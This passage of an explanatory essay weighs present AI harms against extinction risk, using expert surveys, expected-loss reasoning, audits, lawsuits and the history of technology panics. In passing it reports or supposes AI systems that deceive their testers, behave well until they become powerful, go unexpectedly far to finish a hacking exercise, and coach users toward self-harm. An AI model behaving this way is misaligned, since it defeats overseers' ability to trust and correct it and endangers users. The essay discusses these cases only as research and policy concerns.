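The argument's weakest assumption is that no useful warning will come first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Some of the forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view, since the heads of the leading American laboratories were calling for a slowdown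 within weeks. But a warning is little use to a government that has no means of acting on it, and a system clever enough to behave well until it is powerful would not give one.

### The expected loss

Advocates often express the stakes as an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. Spread over a century, that is 8 million a year, roughly as many as tobacco kills now and a far greater loss than any present harm from AI.

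If the chance is 0.01%, the same multiplication gives 800,000 expected deaths, or 8,000 a year over a century. A single faulty medical program, used in enough hospitals, might do as much damage. There would then be a strong case for addressing wrongful arrests, lost jobs and faked sexual images first, though comparing them with deaths requires moral judgement as well as arithmetic. The ranking of future against present harms therefore depends on a disputed probability.

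The total also doesn't measure what money or attention would achieve. Suppose a research programme removes one hundredth of the risk. If the risk is 10%, the programme lowers it to 9.9% and saves 8 million expected lives. If the risk is 0.01%, it saves 8,000. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk, the programme saves none, whereas a hospital that tests its software can expect some benefit this year.

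### What experts say the probability is

The best-known figures come from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of around 15%. One group of 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

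The answers depended on the question's wording. A second group, asked only about the next 100 years, also gave a median of 5%. A third, asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, gave 10%. Together these answers are incoherent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. People tend to judge an event more probable when a question spells out how it would happen. The mean also fell to 9% when respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

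Critics suspect that worried people were more likely to take part in the survey. Katja Grace, who leads it, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median of 5%. That is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that part of this "expert" estimate comes from people who had barely considered the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because, he says, the questions come from an existential-risk perspective. Self-selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first question to an audience at Harvard, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

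A University College London survey seems to point the other way. More than 4,200 AI researchers took part in the summer of 2024, a response rate of 4%, and 3,718 answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use, the most common answer.

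The two surveys are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about criminals. Grace's respondents had similar priorities. Of eleven future scenarios, they were most concerned about the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most also called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Their answers support taking catastrophe seriously but give little reason to prioritize it over other concerns.

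Professional forecasters have given lower figures. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a good record on short-range predictions, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Those estimates equate to about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Astral Codex Ten points out that even a nuclear war would be very unlikely to meet that condition.

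The most recent of these is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, whose panel began with more than 300 experts. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI advances slowly up to 2030, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If it advances rapidly, the figures were 1% and 10%. A tenth of humanity is 800 million people, so even the 2% estimate means at least 16 million expected deaths.

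Chatbots give a more settled answer than these surveys justify. When Kauk put Grace's first question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10% and most were close to it. He thinks the models are probably averaging what people have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist.

### Acting on a guess

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave his figure as 10–20% over three decades, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* listed him at 50%. The periods differ, so the numbers don't strictly conflict, but they are too imprecise for government planning. Another 10% estimate refers to a far smaller disaster. NDTV's *Will AI End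 Humanity?* cites more than 270 experts who gave a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years.

Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that decides to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on how large the benefits and harms will be, usually without admitting it. She would rather have the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of one official. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contains a similar defence, that no objective probability exists but subjective ones still help in setting priorities. Grace also says that her figures are rough and that closer study is often better than acting on the exact numbers. That modest position is sound and justifies research, monitoring and preparation, but it doesn't help anyone choose between estimates of 0.01% and 10%,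 which they would need to do to rank extinction against present harms.

Another objection is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, at least 10 million billion people could live on it. If they count as part of the loss, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a billion is worth 10 million expected lives. Nobody could check whether a policy had such a tiny effect, so people could claim it for almost any policy, including Yudkowsky's proposed air strikes. A company could use the same reasoning to justify building superintelligence as fast as possible, on the grounds that a rival would be more careless.

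Defenders can answer that their case doesn't depend on future generations or tiny probabilities, because a 5% chance of killing everyone now alive is reason enough to act. Households insure against fires that are much less likely. This argument works for people who accept a probability of a few per cent, but not for those who think the true figure is thousands of times smaller. A better answer, which applies at any probability, is to include the dangers of the remedy in the same calculation. Bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war. The July signatories' request is much easier to justify, because a government that prepares the means to slow AI development and never needs them has lost comparatively little.

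## The case against having to choose

Ranking present harms against catastrophe requires knowing how likely catastrophe is, and nobody does. Some researchers think governments can often do without the ranking, because the two kinds of danger share some causes and many remedies. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" stop fighting and regroup, with everyone who cares about AI's social effects on one side and researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest on the other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see privacy and algorithmic bias as disconnected from the risks of superhuman machines.

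One cause of both present harms and future risks is that companies rely on their own tests when they release systems. Epic's sepsis program looked accurate until hospitals used it. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how far its models would go to finish a hacking exercise. People who worry only about patients and people who worry only about rogue machines could both want outsiders to check these systems.

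Most of these proposals for reconciliation, though, come from people who study extreme risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Baum was at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and two further proposals, from 2020 and 2021, each had an author at an institute known for studying extreme risks. Their origin doesn't make the proposals wrong, but ethics researchers who think extinction already gets too much attention have less reason to welcome a merger.

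### What "near" and "long" mix up

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, blame part of the dispute on vocabulary. They found that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced an AI system is, how far into the future its effects reach, how well anyone understands the problem, and how large the harm could be. Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. Current products that collect large amounts of data, for example, may permanently change how much privacy people expect. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers may neglect such problems because they fit neither camp.

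The two words also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on when it would arrive. They actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. "Long-term" has since become an even worse label, because Hinton and others now talk about catastrophe within a decade.

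Some of the dispute would remain even with better vocabulary. Prunkl and Whittlestone admit that working on well-understood problems is in tension with working on potentially enormous ones, and they suspect this tension drives the split. Someone who believes the worst-off people should come first also has a reason to work on discrimination, regardless of the forecasts for AI.

### How small harms might add up

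Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the bolder claim that present harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. In the familiar story, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligence wrecks civilisation in one abrupt event. In her "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions and markets until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a serious problem.

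Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through networked appliances, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of news start to riot. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. David Krueger describes a similar gradual route to disaster, but his ends with machines in power rather than nobody.

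One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a crisis would spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from COVID-19. Her argument is therefore more convincing for catastrophic risk than for existential risk, and she allows for that weaker reading. She gives no probability, and suggests testing the idea with computer simulations.

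Even if Kasirzadeh is right, only some present harms would contribute to collapse. Mass disinformation plausibly weakens a society's ability to handle an emergency, but it is hard to see how Robert Williams's wrongful arrest would. She accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. If advocates justified work on present harms only as a way to prevent collapse, people like Williams would have a weaker claim than they have now.

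Kasirzadeh's practical proposal is easier to accept. Separate bodies would monitor AI's effects in each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks. A central authority would oversee the most advanced systems.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing why

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who can't settle an argument about principles endorse the same rule for their own reasons and leave the argument for later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. Stix and Maas recommend the method when a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute won't end soon.

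They identify four areas where it might work for AI: research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. A civil liberties campaigner might want limits on surveillance because the police abuse it today, while a longtermist might want the same limits because a future government could use AI surveillance to entrench its values permanently.

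Independent audits can address both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, demands them in the same list as protections for workers and rules against biased hiring software. The 2023 pause letter also called for independent auditors. For people concerned with present harms, an audit can show who bears a system's errors, as Buolamwini and Gebru's did, or whether a medical program works in an actual hospital. For people concerned with catastrophe, it can show whether a model deceives its testers or could help someone make a pathogen, and whether a company's safety claims hold up, which METR examined at Anthropic. Both kinds of auditor need access to the system and the freedom to publish what they find, and one law could provide these to both.

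Present harms and future catastrophes need different tests. Roytburg and Miller point out that safety researchers mostly rely on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, while ethics researchers examine how a system treats people in its social setting. A month spent testing for pathogen risks would reveal nothing about false arrests. Roytburg and Miller suggest combined tests, which a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treated different groups fairly.

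Without that kind of detail, a law requiring "audits" could win everyone's support without settling the dispute. Stix and Maas warn against an agreement so vague that it hides the disagreement without producing a usable policy. The voluntary accord that President Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026 has this weakness. According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, it calls for outside evaluators and auditors, but the companies are to set the safety standards among themselves.

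Stix and Maas add that an agreement of this kind can break down suddenly when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. They say it can also end a useful argument before the two sides have found a policy that both would have preferred.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller's study is the main evidence that members of the two fields don't work together as much as their many shared problems might suggest. It uses a co-authorship network, in which each researcher is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Such a network doesn't record whether people read, cite or respect each other's work.

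Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "predictive policing". A language model then discarded papers about other topics, leaving 6,442. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if it had terms from only one list, and labelled authors based on their papers. These labels are rough. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, although both can describe trying to find out why a program refused someone a loan. Auditing appears on both lists.

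Safety authors have 73.5% of their links within their own group, and ethics authors have 68.2%. These figures combine to give the overall 83.1% only if the calculation used just two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the authors who use both vocabularies or assigned each of them to a side. Such authors make up about half of the network, and either choice makes the divide look sharper than it is.

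The study's abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections between the fields, but the detailed results give a similar figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaborators that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the whole network, wherever one draws the line between the fields.

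Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, and this is a better sign of separation. The gap is real, but it doesn't show hostility. Researchers tend to find co-authors in their own departments and at their own conferences, among people with similar training. A sociologist who interviews content moderators and an engineer who studies reward hacking could admire each other's work without having a paper to write together. The same chains connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, a smaller share than across the two fields, and that isn't evidence that ethics researchers dislike one another.

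*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. Another large group dealt with the difficulty of monitoring AI systems, including privacy violations and models that nobody can interpret. The few papers on existential risk were in the smallest group. Much of this work would be as useful to a hospital that uses AI as to someone trying to control a superintelligence.

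Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method favoured that result to some extent. They searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", though they dropped papers that gave no safety motive. They ended the search on 1 November 2023 and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss existential risk at length. They also missed much of what AI companies publish themselves. The review shows that "AI safety" covers a great deal of ordinary engineering, but it can't show that the people who warn about extinction are doing that engineering.

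### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

Campaigners have joined forces in court. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. One of the three, Heat Initiative, works to protect children from harmful technology. In the groups' press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Heat Initiative's chief executive, Brooke Istook, says chatbots have pushed children toward suicide and AI tools have turned children's photographs into sexual abuse material. Istook adds that if companies lose control of stronger systems, the protections the group has spent years fighting for won't be enough.

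The complaint uses executives' warnings as evidence against their companies. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs cite Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. The plaintiffs treat these statements as an admission that the companies knowingly sell something dangerous, and argue that doing so breaks California's unfair competition law and creates a public nuisance. Bender and Hanna regard such talk as hype, but a company would find it awkward to argue in its defense that its chief executive was exaggerating.

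The remedy they want is less balanced than their complaints. Athrappully reports that they asked the court to ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. This would leave today's chatbots and image generators on sale, including the kinds that Istook described. Lawsuits by eight American states address the two concerns more evenly. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the states allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values.

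### Limited time, and policies that conflict

Joint action uses up time and money. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work. They have a legal reason to stress this, since a private party can sue under California's unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property. Even so, staff who spend a year trying to freeze future models can't spend that year getting abusive images taken down. Experiments can test whether public concern is limited, but charities clearly have limited payrolls, and legislators have only so many days in a session.

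Stix and Maas reply that fighting over policymakers' attention may leave both sides with less of it, because politicians start to see them as rival interest groups rather than a body of experts. Some organisations work on both problems. The Tech Oversight Project, which also campaigns on young people's safety online, supported New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law signed in December 2025. Working on both is a good answer where one measure serves both purposes, as a well-designed audit law would, but it doesn't help with measures that serve only one. Stix and Maas concede that there are some.

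The harder cases are policies that may reduce one kind of harm while increasing the other, such as rules on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Outside researchers can check open models for bias without a company's permission, and small groups can adapt them to neglected languages. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies, so someone who fears engineered pathogens may want to keep the most capable models closed. But closed models concentrate power, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to licensing. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has a commercial interest in the question, made a similar complaint in August 2026.

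A limit based on capability would remove part of the conflict. The small, specialised models that Gebru favours are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so a rule could leave them alone, restrict only the strongest systems, and give auditors supervised access to those. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) shows that people from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla, Google DeepMind and Meta have at least worked on the problem together. But keeping the strongest models closed would still leave them in the hands of a few companies, so a legislator who fears both a pathogen and a monopoly would have to decide which is worse.

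## The view that fear of AI is another technology panic

Some people reject the argument over which AI dangers to put first because they think public alarm about AI is itself the problem. They say that people have dreaded new technologies for centuries, that the dread was usually mistaken, and that governments do damage when they act on it. A technology panic is public alarm about a new technology that is out of proportion to the harm later found, so nobody can be sure that an alarm was a panic until the harm has had time to appear.

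### Who calls the alarm a panic or a hoax

The best-known version of this view comes from Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. In June 2023, a week after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction, he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website, a16z. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

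Andreessen argues that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "moral panic", a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, or at least society. He relies on Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past panics. He accepts that many useful technologies have also done harm, and he doesn't claim that a panic proves there is nothing to fear. He objects that a panic inflates a reasonable concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly.

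He then considers five fears about AI and rejects four. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error" because, he argues, software isn't alive and so wants nothing. This is his weakest argument, since the safety researchers' case, including Stuart Russell's example of the coffee robot, doesn't depend on the machine being alive.

Andreessen's response to the fear that AI will ruin society is mostly about hate speech and misinformation. He expects any rule against harmful output to grow into censorship, as he thinks happened on social media. He describes algorithmic bias as the mathematical counterpart of hate speech, which reduces it to a dispute about what people may say and leaves out wrongful arrests like Robert Williams's.

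He answers the fear of mass unemployment with standard economics. Machines make goods cheaper, so customers have money left to spend on other things, and somebody has to produce those. He points out that in late 2019, after two decades of warnings about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. He also doubts that AI's owners will keep all the gains, because they can make more money by selling to everyone.

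He accepts one fear, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI are enough to deal with it, and he regards Chinese dominance of the technology as a greater danger. He dismisses rogue machines and most of the present harms that campaigners worry about, but not every route to catastrophe, since the crimes he lists include making a bioweapon.

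Andreessen also questions the motives of people who want regulation. He compares them to the supporters of Prohibition, who included "Baptists" who believed in the ban on alcohol and "bootleggers" who profited from illegal sales. He counts salaried AI safety experts and AI ethicists among the bootleggers, and expects big companies to use regulation to shut out competitors. His own opinion is suspect by the same test, because strict rules could cost his firm money. He concedes that the arguments for regulation need an answer whatever the motives behind them.

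President Trump has gone further than Andreessen. On 14 September 2026 he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he was answering Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had just asked for more government oversight. Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* counted six posts that day. In one, he called the AI story "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) includes remarks he made a week later, in which he blamed "the same people" who had said that everyone would be dead.

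A hoax is a deliberate deception, whereas people in a panic believe what they are saying. Trump and Andreessen also disagree about motives. Andreessen thinks companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition, but Trump asked why an industry's leaders would request rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump also cites global warming as a false alarm, but the scientific evidence supports those warnings.

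It is less clear whether Trump also dismisses present harms. The phrase "all other things bad" would cover them, and he described opposition to data centres as part of a conspiracy, but most of his remarks were about robots and a machine takeover. The same day, he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference and also considers the risks overblown. According to ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call with Nvidia CEO*, Trump repeated that it was all a hoax but added that "we have to be careful". Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with the AI companies.

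Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Adam Thierer, who both write about technology, also see alarm about AI as a repeat of an old pattern. Some critics apply the idea mainly to present harms. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that part of the current concern may fade as people get used to AI, much as concern about early portable cameras did. It also contends that blackmail with deepfakes isn't a new moral problem, because everyone already knows that blackmail is wrong. That may be good advice for philosophers choosing a research topic, but a government has reason to act when people generally agree that something is wrong.

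Timnit Gebru, by contrast, dismisses only the fear of a future catastrophe. In an interview that Salon quoted in September 2026, she called the "machine-god narrative" a distraction from autonomous weapons, climate damage, and employers who use AI as an excuse to cut staff. She and Andreessen both compare believers in a coming superintelligence to a cult, but she wants more regulation of companies and he wants less.

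### What sociologists mean by a moral panic

Andreessen's term comes from sociology, where it has a more exact meaning. Stanley Cohen made it famous in 1972 with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of the British reaction to seaside fights between two groups of young people, the mods and the rockers. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides Cohen's definition into six steps:

1. A condition, an event or a group of people starts to look like a threat to society's values.
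2. The mass media present it in a simplified, stereotyped form.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other respectable people condemn it.
4. Recognised experts offer diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities find ways of coping, or more often fall back on old ones.
6. The problem disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

Cohen thought four groups drove the process: the news media, campaigners he called "moral entrepreneurs", people with official power such as police and politicians, and the public. He gave the media the largest part, especially early on. Reporters exaggerated the fights, predicted worse to come if nobody acted, and turned the words "mod" and "rocker" into symbols of danger. News organisations normally look for people who disrupt the social order, and the fights supplied them. Cohen did not think journalists had conspired to cover the fights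 this way. Parliament then strengthened a drugs bill that was already on its way and passed a new law on criminal damage.

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising a moral panic: public concern rises, people become hostile to whoever they blame, a fair number of people agree that the threat is real, the reaction is out of proportion to the harm, and the panic starts and fades quickly. Goode and Ben-Yehuda considered disproportion fundamental. The American alarm over missing children in the 1980s illustrates it. After a stranger abducted and murdered Adam Walsh, a young boy, in 1981, campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing each year. Congress passed two laws, and from 1985 journalists began to criticise the numbers as too high.

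But the murder was real, and so were other abductions. Cohen insisted that calling something a moral panic doesn't mean the problem is imaginary. Critcher found that some cases were almost entirely fabricated, some exaggerated a small problem, and others distorted a large one. People who use "panic" to mean "false alarm" therefore claim more than the theory supports.

Disproportion is also the hardest criterion to establish for AI. Polls can measure concern and agreement. ITPro cites a University of Maryland study in which 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted a government agency to regulate and monitor AI. But nobody can say whether that is too much concern without knowing how large the danger is, and experts' estimates vary widely. Critics of the theory similarly object that the word "panic" implies that frightened people are irrational before anyone has examined their reasons.

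### Media panics and the Sisyphean cycle

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner adapted Cohen's idea to new media such as film and comics. In a chapter of Nicholas and O'Malley's *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media*, Critcher lists the features of what Drotner calls a "media panic". Existing media start and spread the discussion. People become emotional and treat the new medium as wholly good or, more often, wholly bad. Adults do the talking, mostly about children. Many of the most vocal have a professional interest as librarians, critics or academics. A panic typically begins with a single shocking case, peaks when officials or professionals step in, and fades once they seem to have solved the problem.

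Unlike a classic moral panic, a media panic doesn't need a villain, because the object itself can be the threat. Drotner gives several reasons why these panics recur. Modern societies encourage individual choice but still want people to behave alike. Young people take to new media first, which makes adults feel less competent. Teachers, librarians and intellectuals fear losing their authority over culture, and adults who say they are protecting children may be mourning their own childhood.

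*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports an experimental finding that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young, which fits the explanation about generations. The finding helps explain where a fear comes from, but it can't show that the fear is wrong, and the paper includes a warning that a truly dangerous invention may still come along.

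Buckingham and Jensen (2012), in *Beyond 'Media Panics'*, object that researchers who use the theory claim to be more rational than the people they study. They also think it encourages a "presentist" view of history, which judges the past by today's knowledge and concerns, and neglects the hopes people also expressed about new media. Andreessen's list of past panics is open to the same criticism, because it includes only the fears.

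Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, proposed the most detailed account of why such alarms repeat, a cycle with four stages. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) compares researchers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must forever push a boulder uphill because it always rolls back down.

The first is panic creation. Many people assume that technology changes society on its own and that nobody can control it, a belief called technological determinism. When a device spreads quickly, especially among children, they connect it to whatever already worries them, such as crime or depression. Editors, religious leaders and politicians speak out, and the fear grows.

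Orben calls the second stage "political outsourcing". Politicians can win favourable headlines by defending children against an unpopular industry, which is easier than tackling poverty or poor schools. Since they don't know what to do about the technology, they pay scientists to find out. Researchers have reason to welcome this, because a subject in the news brings funding and prestige.

At the third stage, "wheel reinvention", the scientists start almost from scratch. They have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they can't build on research into the previous technology. They first ask whether the device as a whole harms children in general. They take years to reach better questions about which children are affected, what content affects them, and whether unhappy children simply use the device more.

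By the fourth stage, "no progress; new panic", people have built their lives around the technology and governments would find it expensive to change, but the evidence is still incomplete. Then a newer technology arrives, public attention moves to it, and researchers begin again.

Sceptics of technology regulation have found the theory useful. The American think tank ITIF interviewed Orben for a podcast, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), whose introduction blames "generations of fear mongers" for worries about everything from bicycles to email. Orben, however, thinks inventors will sooner or later produce a seriously harmful technology, and that society needs to be able to spot it quickly. She therefore wants researchers to work faster, and governments to act on incomplete evidence and keep correcting their policies. She rejects heavy restriction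 as a precaution, partly because it ignores a technology's benefits, but her main complaint is that the cycle leaves governments unable to tell which fears deserve action.

### Novels, radio, comics and television

Novels became popular in the 18th century, and critics soon warned of "reading mania". They blamed it for reckless and immoral behaviour, and some worried that novels would distract women from their role in society. Nobody yet expected scientists to settle such questions, so the claim went largely untested. By the 19th century critics were making similar complaints about cheap popular fiction. This is the oldest of the usual examples and the least informative, because there are no measurements of harm to compare with the fear.

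Concern about radio is better documented. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16, and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. She also found that the keenest followers were more nervous and slept worse, but this finding can't show whether the dramas upset the children or anxious children were drawn to them. The *New York Times* asked whether too much radio would make children ill, since the body could not "be kept up at the jazz rate forever". Officials and parents eventually turned their attention to television, and concern about radio almost disappeared.

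Newspapers had a commercial reason to portray radio as dangerous, because it competed with them for audiences and advertising. The most famous radio scare followed the 1938 broadcast of "The War of the Worlds", a play about an invasion from Mars. Newspapers reported mass panic among listeners, but later research found that the press had greatly exaggerated the public's fright.

In the 1950s people feared that comic books made children violent. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham wrote in 1954 that they contributed to "many children's maladjustments". He compared a sensible society to a gardener who sprays the whole field against pests instead of looking for the fault in a single plant. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised his book in the *New York Times*. Senator Estes Kefauver gained national attention by leading an inquiry into comics. Restrictive laws followed, and the industry adopted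 a code so strict that many people left the business.

Carol Tilley later found that Wertham had altered evidence. This makes comics the strongest case for the panic view, since politicians relied on an unreliable expert and teenage violence remained a serious concern despite the measures. Politicians then blamed other media for it. Tilley's discovery discredits Wertham's evidence, but it doesn't prove that comics never harmed a child.

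Concern then shifted to television. Young people were watching more of it while Americans worried about youth violence, so the government set up a task force to review the evidence. The task force concluded that violence on television was "one major contributory factor" in the country's violent behaviour. Yet a large British study by Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues had found that television neither made children more aggressive nor dominated their lives. As late as 1989, an editorial in *Pediatrics* told doctors not to play down television's effects just because solid statistical proof was missing.

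Orben regards this as a sign that policymakers asked for science and then used only the parts they liked. The criticism is fair, but the research didn't show that television was harmless. The accumulated evidence suggested that its effects varied a great deal and depended on what people watched. A parent who objected to a particular violent programme may have been right even if the general alarm was excessive.

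### From video nasties to video games

In the early 1980s British newspapers encouraged the next alarm, which was that children were watching "video nasties", low-budget horror films on cassette. The *Daily Mail* ran front-page headlines such as "Ban video sadism now", and one of its stories suggested that a film had possessed a boy. In 1984 Parliament passed the Video Recordings Act, which made it illegal to supply a video that the British Board of Film Classification had not examined and classified.

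A campaign like the *Mail*'s can sell newspapers. Fog (2004) argues in a working paper that competition pushes news organisations towards stories about danger, crime and disaster, because these hold an audience. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't establish why the *Mail*'s editors ran this campaign. They may have both believed the story and profited from it. Horror videos also threatened publishers' business less than radio had, since radio sold its own advertising.

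Video games then faced the same accusation as comics and television, that they made young people aggressive. This time, much of the argument was among psychologists. In a 2002 article, Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson linked violent games to hostile expectations, meaning that players expected other people to act aggressively. Other researchers disputed this line of work, and in a 2014 review Malte Elson and Christopher Ferguson described a debate that had "gone astray" after 25 years. Orben cites the split as an example of what happens when a field has no shared theory or standards of proof.

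Governments acted on games before psychologists agreed about them. South Korea, for example, barred adolescents from online games for part of the day to limit how much they played. Researchers have examined the policy's effect on internet addiction and sleep, which are different problems from violence. A single technology can attract several fears at once, and a study that found no link between games and violence would not show whether children were getting enough sleep.

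The video game dispute supports the panic view less strongly than Wertham's campaign against comics does. A later researcher exposed faults in the central evidence against comics, but experts were still divided over games after decades of study. Critics could call the alarm over games exaggerated, but they could not cite an agreed finding that games had done no harm.

### Social media, an unfinished case

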